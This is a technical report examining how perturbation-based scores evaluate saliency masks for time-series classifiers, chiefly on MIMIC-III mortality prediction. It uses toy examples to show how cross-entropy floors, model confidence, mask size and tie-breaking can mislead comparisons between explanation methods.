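# Perturbation-based scores for saliency masks on time-series classifiers, and where they mislead

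## What a saliency mask is and how changing the input tests it

A time-series classifier is a model that assigns a record of measurements over time to one of a fixed number of classes, such as normal or abnormal for a heartbeat. A record with T time steps and D features (measured quantities, such as heart rate) is a table of T × D numbers. Each entry, called a cell, holds one feature's value at one time step. From this table, the classifier computes a probability for each class, with the probabilities summing to one, and predicts the class with the largest probability.

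Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights why it classified a particular patient as high-risk. A saliency mask is an attempt to explain a single prediction. It is an array of the same shape as the input, with an importance score for each cell. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, meaning the rate at which the output changes as a cell changes slightly. Others alter cells and record how the output changes, and others train the mask by optimisation. These methods often disagree. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) shows two masks for the same series and the same network, produced by two popular gradient methods, that highlight different stretches of the series. Anyone who wants to use either mask needs a way to tell which to believe.

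Scores can be signed or unsigned. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) defines a signed attribution as positive where a cell raises the probability of the predicted class and negative where it lowers it, and an unsigned attribution as only the size of the effect. For example, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) computes a signed explanation of a handwritten 3 for the class "9". The gap at the upper left, where a 9 would have a closed loop, counts against that class, while the gap at the lower left counts for it. An unsigned mask would mark both gaps as important without showing this difference. Taking absolute values turns a signed mask into an unsigned one, but the signs can't be recovered afterward.

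The word "mask" has conflicting uses. In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021), a mask value of 1 marks a salient cell, which the method leaves unchanged, while it blurs or averages away cells with values near 0. Jang and colleagues use the opposite convention inside their method, where 1 marks a cell that they scale down to zero and 0 marks a cell that they keep. Both groups also run tests in which "masking" 10% or 20% of the input means destroying the cells with the highest scores, so a reader has to check each time which cells the model still receives. In this report, a high score always means important, a test *replaces* cells, and the masked fraction is the share of cells replaced.

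### Why there is no answer key

Real data do not contain a correct mask to compare a saliency mask with. A hospital record includes the outcome, and a physician can add an opinion about which readings were ominous, but neither establishes which cells the network used. The network may have picked up a spurious correlation that no physician would think of. A mask should therefore be judged on its faithfulness, which is how well it identifies what the model used, as opposed to what is true of the data. Samek and colleagues had already argued this for images. A heatmap (their term for a saliency mask over pixels) need not match human intuition or even fall on the object in the photograph, since the classifier can depend on the background.

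People can use intuition to judge explanations of image classifiers, but time series are harder. Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, argued that raw time series are so large and so hard to interpret, even for domain experts, that judging explanations by eye is not feasible. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on TimeSeries Data* (2021) agreed and found no quality metric recognised across the field. Synthetic data, where the researcher decides which cells determine the label, solve this problem only if the trained model relies on those cells, and Jang and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees it does.

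So researchers tested masks by experiment instead. Overwriting a cell's value should change the model's output if the model depends on that cell, and should not change it otherwise.

The idea came from image work. Bach and colleagues had inverted the pixels of small handwritten digits, which is simple because, as *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) notes, those pixels are almost binary. Samek and colleagues extended the method to colour photographs. They ranked the regions of an image by heatmap score, then overwrote patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, one at a time from the top-ranked down, and ran the classifier again after each. After 100 patches they had overwritten 15.7% of the image. They scored each heatmap by the average fall in the classifier's output over these steps, and compared it with a random ordering of patches. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three collections,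 repeating the random draws ten times. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, scored best on all three collections. Heatmaps based on plain gradients did worse than random order on one of them. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the images in that collection lying outside the data on which the classifier had trained, where its gradients are unreliable.

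Schlegel and colleagues applied the test to time series in 2019, using five explanation methods and ten datasets. They changed every time point whose importance exceeded a threshold, such as the 90th percentile, by either setting it to zero or inverting it (subtracting it from the maximum), and measured how much accuracy the classifier lost. As a control, they changed the same number of points at random. If a mask is good, changing the points it marks should reduce accuracy more than changing random points. On a small convolutional network, setting points to zero gave a normalised loss of 0.48 for DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences in activation back to the input, and 0.17 for random points. Inverting points on the same network gave 0.45 for both DeepLIFT and random points, and 0.39 for LRP. They called their results preliminary, and these figures are averages over quite different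 datasets, but the two tests used the same masks and differed only in the replacement value, which is the value put in place of the original.

Accuracy is also a problematic measure here because it reintroduces the true labels. Suppose a network relies on a spurious cell and a mask correctly marks it. Replacing that cell can make the network *more* accurate, so the mask scores badly even though it is correct. Jang and colleagues make this objection, and it explains a change in practice that had begun some years earlier. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) reports the average absolute change in the prediction alongside the loss of performance, because the change in prediction needs no labels. The prediction shift is this difference between the classifier's output on the original series and its output on the series with cells replaced. Most of the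 later scores build on it.

### The intensive-care task

Nearly all of these papers use MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified records from about 40,000 intensive-care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) used 48 hours of a patient's data to predict the risk of death in the next 48. They extracted 22,988 adult admissions with 8 vital signs, 20 laboratory values and a few fixed facts such as age, and averaged the measurements within each hour. Their classifier was a recurrent network, which reads the series one step at a time and carries a memory forward. It reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 on held-out patients, which means it had a 79% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5.

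Crabbé and van der Schaar reran the task with 31 features, which gives 48 × 31 = 1,488 cells per patient. They replaced each top-ranked cell with its feature's average over the 48 hours and compared the network's output before and after. Jang and colleagues restored a laboratory variable that the original preparation had accidentally dropped, giving 32 features and 1,536 cells, and filled missing entries differently. Figures from different papers on "the MIMIC-III mortality task" therefore come from closely related setups but are not strictly comparable.

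Most patients in these records survive. In another preparation of the database, with 76 features, *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) reports 13.23% positive labels. A typical patient may have little risk to explain, and Tonekaboni and colleagues tested the removal of the top 50 observations only on patients whose predicted risk had changed sharply during the stay. Many cells are also copies, because hospitals do not draw blood every hour and Tonekaboni and colleagues carried each laboratory result forward until the next one arrived. Replacing one cell inside a run of copies leaves the same value an hour earlier and an hour later.

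Two studies of this task also ranked the same two methods in opposite orders. In 2020 Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the top 50 observations and measured the drop in the area under the ROC curve. The drop was 0.133 for their own method, FIT, and 0.056 for Integrated Gradients, an older method that adds up gradients along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. In 2025 Jang and colleagues removed 50 cells per patient, one after another, and added up the prediction shifts. Integrated Gradients scored 0.342 and FIT 0.015. The studies differed in their patients, their way of filling gaps and their replacement values as well as in the score, so the comparison does not show what caused the reversal. A claim that one method gives the better mask on MIMIC-III is therefore incomplete unless it includes the test used.

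### A toy classifier

A case small enough to do by hand helps to locate what can go wrong. Take a series with four cells and a classifier with two classes. Each cell makes a fixed contribution to the log-odds of the predicted class (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other class). The contributions are +3, −3, +1 and +1, and the log-odds are simply their sum, 2. The probability follows from the logistic function:

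p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.881

In this example, we define replacing a cell as setting its contribution to zero. We therefore know the correct signed mask, which is the list of contributions. The correct unsigned mask is 3, 3, 1, 1. Replacing one cell at a time gives the following results.

| Cell replaced | Log-odds afterwards | Probability afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0.881 | – |
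| +3 | −1 | 0.269 | −0.61 |
| −3 | 5 | 0.993 | +0.11 |
| either +1 | 1 | 0.731 | −0.15 |

The test easily finds the +3 cell, but ranking the cells by the size of the shift puts the −3 cell last. The −3 cell contributes three times as much as a +1 cell, yet changing it moves the probability less, because the probability is already 0.881 and has little room to rise.

### From "the prediction moved" to "the mask is good"

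According to Baer and colleagues, the key assumption behind these tests is that changing important features should change the output in proportion to their importance. The toy classifier violates this assumption even with a perfect mask and a perfectly clean replacement. In practice, people rely on a looser assumption made up of five premises, and a high score supports a mask only to the extent that all five hold.

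1. Replacing a cell removes its information and does nothing else. In the toy this is true by decree. In a real series the replacement value is itself an input, and Schlegel and colleagues warned in 2019 that a zero may be exactly what an anomaly looks like. The premise can fail in the other direction too, as with the laboratory results that survive in neighbouring cells.

2. The effects of several cells do not offset each other. Tests usually replace many cells at once. Replace the +3 and the −3 cell together, and the log-odds are still 2 and the prediction has not moved at all, although these are the two most important cells in the series.

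3. Equal fractions make equal trials. Researchers hold the masked fraction constant so that no method gains by marking more cells. On the intensive-care task 20% comes to about 298 cells. One mask could spend them on wiping out six features for the whole 48 hours. Another could take every fifth reading from all 31, which probably leaves a recurrent network able to get by on the readings in between. The count is the same and the damage is not.

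4. A shift means the same for every class and every input. Removing a +1 cell costs the toy 0.15 when the log-odds start at 2. Had they started at 6, the same removal would cost 0.004. Classes can differ as well: Baer and colleagues suggest that a classifier may come to associate a value such as zero with one class, so that writing zeros into a series of that class strengthens the prediction it was supposed to disrupt.

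5. The mask was not built to win the score. Crabbé and van der Schaar fit their mask by perturbing the cells with low scores and keeping the output close to the original, with cross-entropy (a measure of mismatch between two sets of class probabilities) as the yardstick. They then grade it by replacing the cells with high scores and computing cross-entropy again. The two procedures are not identical, though they are near neighbours. Samek and colleagues faced a version of this worry in 2015, since Sebastian Bach, one of the inventors of LRP, was also an author of the test that LRP won. Their reply was that the test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks pixels by relevance, which is independent of the rule by which LRP divides up the score. That reply is not open to a mask whose training already consisted of perturbing cells and measuring the output.

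## Four measures of how far the prediction moves

A test on the intensive-care task gives two sets of class probabilities for each patient, one from before the replacement and one from after. The test set has thousands of patients, so researchers summarize these probabilities in a few numbers. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) used accuracy and cross-entropy. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) added comprehensiveness and sufficiency, drawing partly on a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Later papers report all four measures, including *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and work by Jang and colleagues.

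Let p be the original probabilities, with p_c the probability of class c, and let k be the class that the model originally predicted. Let q be the probabilities after replacing the top-ranked cells, and r the probabilities when the top-ranked cells are the only ones left in place. For a single series:

- accuracy = 1 if k still has the largest probability in q, and 0 otherwise (lower is better)
- cross-entropy (CE) = −Σ_c p_c ln q_c (higher is better)
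- comprehensiveness = p_k − q_k (higher is better)
- sufficiency = p_k − r_k (lower is better)

The published figures are averages over the test series. A mask scores better on accuracy, CE and comprehensiveness when replacing the cells it marks disturbs the prediction, because the model supposedly needed those cells. It scores better on sufficiency when the prediction stays the same after all the other cells are replaced. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are signed, so they are negative whenever the replacement makes the model more confident, and the published tables contain many negative entries.

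A simpler version of cross-entropy puts all the weight on the predicted class k, which leaves −ln q_k. The values below show each measure for the toy classifier with contributions +3, −3, +1 and +1 when one cell is replaced at a time.

| Cell replaced | Prediction kept? | Comprehensiveness | CE, all classes | CE, predicted class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | 0 | 0.365 | 0.127 |
| +3 | no | 0.61 | 1.194 | 1.313 |
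| −3 | yes | −0.11 | 0.603 | 0.007 |
| either +1 | yes | 0.15 | 0.432 | 0.313 |

Every measure detects the +3 cell. The −3 cell is equally important, but the two versions of CE move in opposite directions when it is replaced. CE over all classes correctly ranks it above the +1 cells, because replacing it lowers the probability of the other class from 0.119 to 0.007 and the logarithm is very sensitive to that drop. CE on the predicted class alone gives it a lower score than replacing nothing. Accuracy is the same whether the −3 cell, a +1 cell or nothing is replaced.

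A mask can also score well on one of comprehensiveness and sufficiency and badly on the other, even when both are computed correctly. Suppose a network raises an alarm if either of two readings is high, and a patient has both readings high. A mask that marks only one of them has perfect sufficiency, because that reading is enough to raise the alarm, and zero comprehensiveness, because the other reading raises it anyway. If the network instead needs both readings to be high, the same mask scores well on comprehensiveness, because replacing the marked reading stops the alarm, and badly on sufficiency, because keeping only that reading stops it too. The two tests also replace different amounts of the input. When a mask marks 20% of 1,488 cells, comprehensiveness replaces about 298 cells and sufficiency about 1,190.

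### Agreement with the model or with the labels

In the definition above, accuracy means how often the classifier keeps its original prediction, rather than how often it matches the true label, which is the usual meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar define it this way, and Jang and colleagues describe theirs the same way. Enguehard refers only to accuracy on the masked data, which could mean either one.

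The reported accuracy is much more likely to measure agreement with the original predictions than with the true labels. Enguehard reports accuracies from 0.943 to 0.996 after replacing a fifth of the cells. Tonekaboni and colleagues' network for this task had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.79, and in one preparation of the database about 13% of the patients had a positive label. A network of that quality would probably not be right about 99% of patients even with the full record, let alone with a fifth of it replaced.

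Measuring agreement with the original predictions can give a different score from measuring accuracy against the true labels. Suppose there are two classes and N series, and the replacement flips *a* predictions that were right and *b* that were wrong. Agreement falls by (a + b)/N. Accuracy falls by (a − b)/N, since each wrong prediction becomes right when it flips. If the replacement flips 40 predictions out of 1,000, agreement falls by 0.04 whichever 40 they are. Accuracy falls by 0.04 if all 40 were right, and doesn't change if 20 were right and 20 wrong. The model may have depended equally on the marked cells in both cases, but the change in accuracy also depends on whether those cells had led it to the right label, which is partly a property of the data.

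Faithfulness should be measured against the model's original predictions. Accuracy against the labels is useful for other questions, such as which measurements a hospital should keep collecting to make good forecasts.

Accuracy registers a change in the prediction only when it crosses the classification threshold. The accuracy function in tint, the package Enguehard released, drops the top 20% of cells by default and treats an output of 0.5 or more as positive. It therefore counts a patient whose predicted risk falls from 0.98 to 0.51 as unchanged, but counts a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 as a flip.

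### The Dynamask experiment

Crabbé and van der Schaar used accuracy and CE to test their method, Dynamask, on the mortality task. They trained a recurrent network with 200 hidden units on 65% of the admissions and kept 20% for testing. For each test patient, they replaced each method's highest-ranked cells with the feature's average over the 48 hours. They varied the fraction of cells masked and repeated the experiment three times. They compared Dynamask with methods including Integrated Gradients, FIT and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input.

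Replacing the cells Dynamask chose had the largest effect. But accuracy stayed high, and Crabbé and van der Schaar remarked that this kind of replacement rarely produces a counterfactual input, meaning an altered record that receives a different prediction. So the evidence for Dynamask came mostly from changes in probability that didn't change the predicted class. Accuracy may have stayed high because no method found the cells that mattered most, or because replacing cells with a patient's own average is too mild a change to overturn a confident prediction, however good the mask.

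The way Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted the masks also weakens the result. Dynamask normally finds a small set of cells that preserves the prediction, but for the hospital records they used a variant that finds the cells whose perturbation raises cross-entropy (CE) the most. A high CE is therefore close to what they optimized the masks to produce.

Dynamask's lead over Integrated Gradients disappeared when Enguehard reran the comparison. With 20% of the cells replaced by their averages over time, CE was 0.097 for Dynamask (standard deviation 0.005) and 0.098 for Integrated Gradients (standard deviation 0.006). Dynamask left 99.0% of the predictions unchanged and Integrated Gradients 98.8%. Enguehard attributes some differences from the 2021 figures to problems in the original Dynamask code.

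### An unmoved prediction does not score zero

All eight established methods in Enguehard's rerun have a CE between 0.093 and 0.098. It would be natural to read 0.097 as a small but real effect. Most of it is probably no effect at all, because CE has a floor. To see where the floor comes from, add and subtract Σ_c p_c ln p_c in the definition:

−Σ_c p_c ln q_c = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c + Σ_c p_c ln(p_c / q_c)

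The term −Σ_c p_c ln p_c is the entropy of the original prediction. It measures the model's uncertainty on the original input and doesn't depend on the mask. The term Σ_c p_c ln(p_c / q_c) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and it is the only term that measures change. If the replacement doesn't change the prediction, CE equals the entropy.

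| Original output | Output after replacement | CE, all classes | KL divergence | CE, predicted class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0 | 0.105 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.551 | 0.226 | 0.511 |
| (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.688 | 0 | 0.598 |

In both versions of CE, a borderline patient whose prediction hasn't moved gets a higher score than a patient whose probability has dropped by 30 points. In the version that uses only the predicted class, an unmoved prediction scores −ln p_k instead of the entropy, and a replacement that makes the model more confident can lower the score below this value, as with the −3 cell in the toy example.

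Some of the papers don't make clear which version of CE they use. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe CE in their main text as a comparison of the two outputs, which suggests the full probabilities, but their formal definition first converts the original output into a class, 0 or 1, and so gives −ln q_k. (The loss they define for fitting masks to classifiers does use the full probabilities.) The definitions in Enguehard and in Liu and colleagues fit either version. Jang and colleagues call CE an entropy difference, which would be zero if the prediction didn't move, but their figures suggest that they compute something else. Feature Occlusion, a method that scores each cell by overwriting it and watching the output, has a CE of 0.101 in their test, even though it keeps 0.991 of the predictions and shifts the average probability by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

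The floor cancels when we subtract the scores of two masks that explain the same network on the same patients. The comparison fails across networks or groups of patients, because the floor is higher when predictions are less confident. Ratios are unreliable even within one table. Jang and colleagues report a CE of 0.374 for DeepLIFT and 0.132 for Integrated Gradients, a ratio of 2.8. If they used all the classes, the floor lies between zero and 0.095, the lowest score in their table, and the ratio of the actual divergences could be anything from 2.8 to about 7.5. Reporting the divergence itself would take no extra work. Failing that, a row for "no cells replaced" would let readers subtract the floor themselves.

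### One experiment, several winners

Jang and colleagues report all four measures for fourteen methods in one test on the mortality task. They replaced the top 20% of cells with zeros and averaged over five cross-validation runs. Six of the methods are enough to show how the measures diverge. Enguehard's ExtrMask trains a network to supply replacement values while it fits the mask. ContraLSP, by Liu and colleagues, also learns replacement values and pushes them toward series unlike the one it is explaining.

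| Method | Predictions kept (lower is better) | CE (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtrMask | 0.932 | 0.485 | 0.234 | −0.084 |
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 0.301 | 0.127 | −0.071 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.974 | 0.374 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.974 | 0.132 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Dynamask | 0.974 | 0.131 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
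| LIME | 0.988 | 0.103 | −0.003 | −0.019 |

ExtrMask scores best on CE, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and ContraLSP scores best on accuracy. The two methods are roughly level on accuracy, because the gap of 0.011 is small relative to the standard errors of 0.005 and 0.006. ExtrMask is far ahead on CE, where the gap of 0.184 is about seven times its own standard error if the two scores are treated as independent.

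The comprehensiveness column helps to explain this. ExtrMask flips 6.8% of the predictions, and no patient's probability can fall by more than 1, so the flipped patients account for at most 0.068 of the average drop of 0.234. At least 0.166 must come from patients whose predicted class stayed the same, and accuracy does not measure that movement. By the same calculation, the patients who did not flip contribute at least 0.048 of ContraLSP's drop of 0.127. It is less clear whether this means ExtrMask has the better masks. In a similar test, Liu and colleagues had found their ContraLSP ahead on CE by 0.357 to 0.318, with standard deviations of around 0.05.

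DeepLIFT's CE is suspicious, which weakens what would otherwise be an even clearer case. It is nearly three times that of Integrated Gradients, although the two methods keep exactly the same share of predictions. If CE depends only on the probability of the predicted class, and the 2.6% of patients whose predictions flip account for the whole difference of 0.242, their CE would have to be about 9.3 higher on average under DeepLIFT. The probability left on their originally predicted class would then be about ten thousand times smaller. If the difference came from small changes in many patients instead, comprehensiveness should differ too, but it differs by only 0.001 between the two methods.

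In earlier tests with zeros at 20%, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had similar scores. Enguehard reports 0.125 and 0.127, respectively, and Liu and colleagues report 0.119 and 0.122. The score for Integrated Gradients is about the same in all three papers, but DeepLIFT's has tripled in the latest. A few extreme outputs or a mistake in the entry could explain the increase.

The sufficiency column has a different problem, which is that lower scores count as better even when they fall below zero. ExtrMask has the best score in the table, −0.084, which means that with four fifths of the record zeroed out, the network is on average 8 points more confident than it was with the whole record. But the test is meant to check whether the kept cells reproduce the original prediction, and a rise of 8 points is as far off as a fall of 8. Ranking the scores by their distance from zero would put Dynamask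 first and ExtrMask last, although an average near zero can also result from rises in some patients cancelling falls in others. The choice of rule affects more than the top places, since LIME is third of the fourteen on sufficiency and near the bottom on accuracy and CE.

### How confidence hides and exaggerates change

All four measures are computed from probabilities, and a probability near 0 or 1 changes very little when the evidence behind it changes. The table shows the effect of the same loss of evidence on patients who start at log-odds of 1, 4 and 8 for the predicted class. In each row, a replacement lowers those log-odds by 3.

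| Probability before | Probability after | Prediction kept? | Comprehensiveness | Rise in CE, predicted class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | 0.119 | no | 0.612 | 1.814 |
| 0.982 | 0.731 | yes | 0.251 | 0.295 |
| 0.9997 | 0.993 | yes | 0.006 | 0.006 |

A mask can therefore get almost no credit for correctly marking the decisive cells of a very confident prediction. On the mortality task, where most patients survive, many predictions may be this confident.

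CE can also be misleading in the other direction. If z is the log-odds of the originally predicted class after the replacement, then −ln q_k = ln(1 + e^(−z)). This is close to zero and nearly flat for large positive z. Once the prediction has flipped and z is strongly negative, it is close to −z, so each further unit drop in log-odds adds about one to CE. If a patient's prediction has already flipped, moving the log-odds from −4 to −12 lowers the probability from 0.018 to 0.000006, a difference hardly anyone would care about. Comprehensiveness rises by only 0.018, but CE triples from about 4 to 12, so a few such patients can largely determine an average over thousands.

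Changing the network's overall confidence without changing its decisions also affects every measure except accuracy. Doubling all the log-odds in the toy classifier leaves every predicted class the same, with or without the replacement, but it raises the comprehensiveness of the +3 cell from 0.61 to 0.86 and lowers that of a +1 cell from 0.15 to 0.10.

Measuring the change in log-odds would avoid the flat stretches, and in the toy example it recovers every contribution exactly. But it would give the three patients in the table equal weight, even though a doctor has little reason to care whether a survival probability is 0.9997 or 0.993. Which scale is better depends on whether the mask should explain the evidence inside the network or the risk figure the doctor sees.

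Confidence may also explain why seven of Jang and colleagues' fourteen methods keep 0.974 or 0.975 of the predictions, although their masks differ a good deal by other measures. This would happen if the network predicted death for only about 2.5% of the patients, and zeros in the right places flipped all of those predictions and almost none of the others. The scores alone can't confirm this, but it fits one of Enguehard's experiments, in which masking the last 12 of the 48 hours, without any saliency method, changed every prediction of death to survival. If this explanation is right, accuracy can't separate methods that have reached 0.974 until one of them starts to overturn predictions of survival.

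## Comparing masks at the same share of the input

A mask that marks more cells tends to score better for that reason alone. Replacing more of the record usually moves the prediction further, which raises comprehensiveness and CE. Keeping more of the record usually keeps the prediction closer to the original, which improves sufficiency. A mask that marks every cell has perfect sufficiency because the test replaces nothing.

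In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) report scores at five fractions of the input between 10% and 50%, which show how much scores change with mask size. On one of their networks, which predicted death in hospital from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data, the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.057 at 10% to 0.110 at 50%. Their own method, TI-SAE, rose from 0.082 to 0.146. TI-SAE scored better at both fractions, but comparing Integrated Gradients at 50% with TI-SAE at 10% would suggest the opposite. Even a random choice of readings scored better as the mask grew. Its sufficiency, for which lower is better, fell from 0.056 when 10% of the readings were kept to 0.012 when half were kept.

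Methods can also differ widely in how many cells they seem to mark. Crabbé and van der Schaar generated synthetic series with 200 time steps and three features. At each step, a hidden state determines whether the second or the third feature sets the probability of the label. The first feature never matters, so exactly 200 of the 600 cells are relevant. They rescaled every method's scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted a cell as marked if it scored above 0.5. By that count, Integrated Gradients marked 87% of the cells (about 522) and Dynamask marked 32% (about 192). A test that replaced every marked cell would therefore have overwritten almost three times as many cells for Integrated Gradients as for Dynamask.

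The rescaling, which subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, may account for much of the 87%. If a method's raw scores run from −3 to +1, a cell with no effect ends up at 0.75 and counts as marked. Without a threshold, the two methods were much closer. A randomly chosen relevant cell outranked a randomly chosen irrelevant one 93% of the time under Dynamask and 91% under Integrated Gradients. Enguehard later repeated the experiment on closely similar data and got very different figures for Integrated Gradients. Averaged over all thresholds, the share of its marked cells that were relevant was 0.918, up from 0.56 in the earlier experiment, and the share of relevant cells that it marked was 0.454, down from 0.78. We would expect both changes if far fewer cells crossed each threshold.

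So researchers need to set the number of marked cells themselves instead of leaving it to the method and its scaling. They have done this by training a mask to a chosen size or by ranking the cells and marking a chosen number from the top.

### Training a mask to a chosen size

The simplest way to keep a trained mask small is to add a penalty λ Σ m to its objective, where the sum runs over all the scores in the mask. The weight λ sets the trade-off between prediction error and mask size but does not fix the size, so two patients with the same λ can end up with masks of very different sizes.

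Crabbé and van der Schaar took a different penalty from work on photographs, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019). It names the share a directly:

L_a(M) = ‖vecsort(M) − r_a‖²

Here vecsort lists the T × D scores of the mask M from lowest to highest, and r_a is a list of the same length containing (1 − a)·T·D zeros followed by a·T·D ones. Suppose a is one half and a mask has four cells, scored 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The sorted scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the target is 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. Any mask with two ones and two zeros has a penalty of zero, wherever the ones are. The penalty therefore fixes how many cells are marked, and the other part of the objective, which measures the prediction error, determines which ones.

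The optimiser starts with every score at 0.5 and a small weight on the penalty, then raises that weight during training, typically a thousandfold. Early on, the prediction error determines which scores rise. Later, the penalty dominates and pushes the scores towards 0 and 1.

This still leaves the choice of a. For that, Crabbé and van der Schaar define the extremal mask, which is the mask at the smallest share that keeps the prediction error below a tolerance ε:

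a* = min { a : L_e(M_a) < ε }

L_e is the mismatch between the original prediction and the prediction from the masked input, and M_a is the best mask of size a. The usual comparison fixes the mask's size, but the extremal mask fixes the error and lets the size vary, so a patient with one decisive reading can have a smaller mask than a patient who declined slowly over two days.

The extremal mask depends on ε and on the list of sizes the researcher tries, and both are open to question in the two-state test. Crabbé and van der Schaar set ε to 0.9 times the error of a mask that keeps every cell. That mask leaves the prediction unchanged, so its cross-entropy is already the lowest possible. No mask can have an error 10% lower, so the rule as printed would reject every mask. Crabbé and van der Schaar may have meant the mask that blurs every cell.

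They also tried only sizes from 15% to 35%, in steps of two percentage points, and the true share was 33.3%. Dynamask's figure of 32% looks less impressive given that range, because 87% was not among the sizes tried. In two further synthetic tests they tried sizes up to 5%, which was exactly the true share. They justified that limit by showing that the error stopped falling at about 5%. On hospital records, where they had no true share to go by, they fitted the masks at 10%.

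Enguehard rejected the area penalty because it isn't clear how to choose a, the share of cells to mark, on complex data, and tuning it means training several masks for every input. Crabbé and van der Schaar needed 3.58 seconds to fit one mask for one hospital patient. At that rate, the roughly 4,600 patients in their test set would take about 4.6 hours at a single size and 23 hours at five sizes. Enguehard's ExtrMask goes back to a penalty on the sum of the scores, with λ set to 1. This takes less computing time, but it doesn't settle how large the mask should be, and λ, unlike a, has no plain meaning.

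### Cutting a ranking at the top k per cent

The other approach works for any method. The researcher sorts the cells by score and replaces the top k%, regardless of how many cells the method would have marked by itself. The mortality task has 1,488 cells, so 5% is 74 cells, 10% is 149 and 20% is 298. A test on the top 50 cells replaces 3.4% of the record, about a sixth of what a 20% test replaces. With the 32 features that Jang and colleagues use, 20% is 307 cells, and 50 cells are 3.3%.

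Replacing a fixed share of the cells requires a complete ranking, and a mask trained to be nearly all zeros and ones doesn't supply one. Suppose a mask gives 74 cells a score of 1 and the other 1,414 a score of 0, and the researcher replaces the top 20%. The mask picks the first 74 cells, but the software's sorting rule picks the other 224, three quarters of the total, from the 1,414 tied cells. If the record is stored hour by hour, a rule that takes tied cells in stored order adds roughly the first seven hours of the stay, and one that takes them in reverse adds the last seven. On this task the sorting rule could largely determine the published score, since Enguehard found that overwriting the last 12 hours changed every prediction of death to survival.

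Exact ties can realistically occur because Dynamask's optimiser clips every score to between 0 and 1 after each step. It is also unclear how Crabbé and van der Schaar avoided the problem on hospital records. Their main text describes repeating the test for various values of a, which suggests a new mask for each fraction, but their appendix gives only masks fitted at 10%. If they used the same masks throughout, every result beyond 10% depends on the ranking of cells whose scores the optimiser had pushed towards zero.

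Ties among the highest scores also cause problems. For each patient, Yeo and colleagues fitted Dynamask at 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the input and kept the mask with the lowest prediction error. If they measured that error by keeping the marked cells, the 50% mask would usually have the lowest error because it keeps the most cells. A test at 10% would then use only a fifth of the marked cells, chosen from scores that are nearly equal. This could be one reason Dynamask did poorly in most of their tests, though they also had to adapt it to a kind of input it wasn't designed for.

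A researcher can partly correct for ties by breaking them at random and averaging over many draws, which removes the bias towards one end of the stay. Fitting a new mask at each tested fraction removes most of the ties, but it gives the trained mask an advantage over methods that must use one ranking for every fraction.

That advantage exists because the best small set of cells need not be part of the best larger set. For example, suppose a network's input has three cells, A, B and C, and its log-odds for the predicted class rise by 2 if A is present and by 3 if B and C are both present. The best single cell is A, because B or C alone contributes nothing. The best pair is B and C, which adds 3, while any pair that includes A adds only 2. Masks trained separately at each size can switch from A to B and C, but a ranking can't, because its top two cells always include its top one. Ranking cells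 and finding the best set of a given size are therefore different tasks, even when the number of cells is the same, and a method can be good at one but limited at the other.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

"The top 20%" could mean 20% of each patient's cells or 20% of all the cells in the test set. A percentile threshold, like the one in Schlegel and colleagues' early tests, allows either reading. The two are equivalent when every mask has the same size, as with Dynamask at a fixed a, but they can differ greatly for gradient-based methods.

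The reason is that the logistic curve flattens at its ends. The slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.105 for a patient with log-odds of 2 and about 0.0003 for a patient with log-odds of 8. A cell that contributes the same evidence in both patients has a gradient about 300 times larger in the first. A threshold over the whole test set would therefore take almost all its cells from patients like the first. Those patients' probabilities also move most easily, so a global threshold could raise the average score without changing the ranking within any patient. Applying the cutoff within each series avoids this, but it selects 298 cells for every patient, including those whose prediction depends on three or four readings.

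The share also depends on whether empty cells count. Yeo and colleagues use 135 variables over 48 hours, or 6,480 cells per patient, and most are empty because nothing was measured in that hour. Their networks either read a list of actual measurements or ignore the empty cells, so replacing an empty cell has no effect. For a patient with 1,000 readings, replacing 10% of the whole grid means replacing 648 cells. A method that ranks actual readings first would overwrite 648 readings, while one that spreads its scores evenly over the grid would overwrite about 100. Yeo and colleagues therefore discard the scores of empty cells before ranking the rest, so at 10% every method replaces 100 readings.

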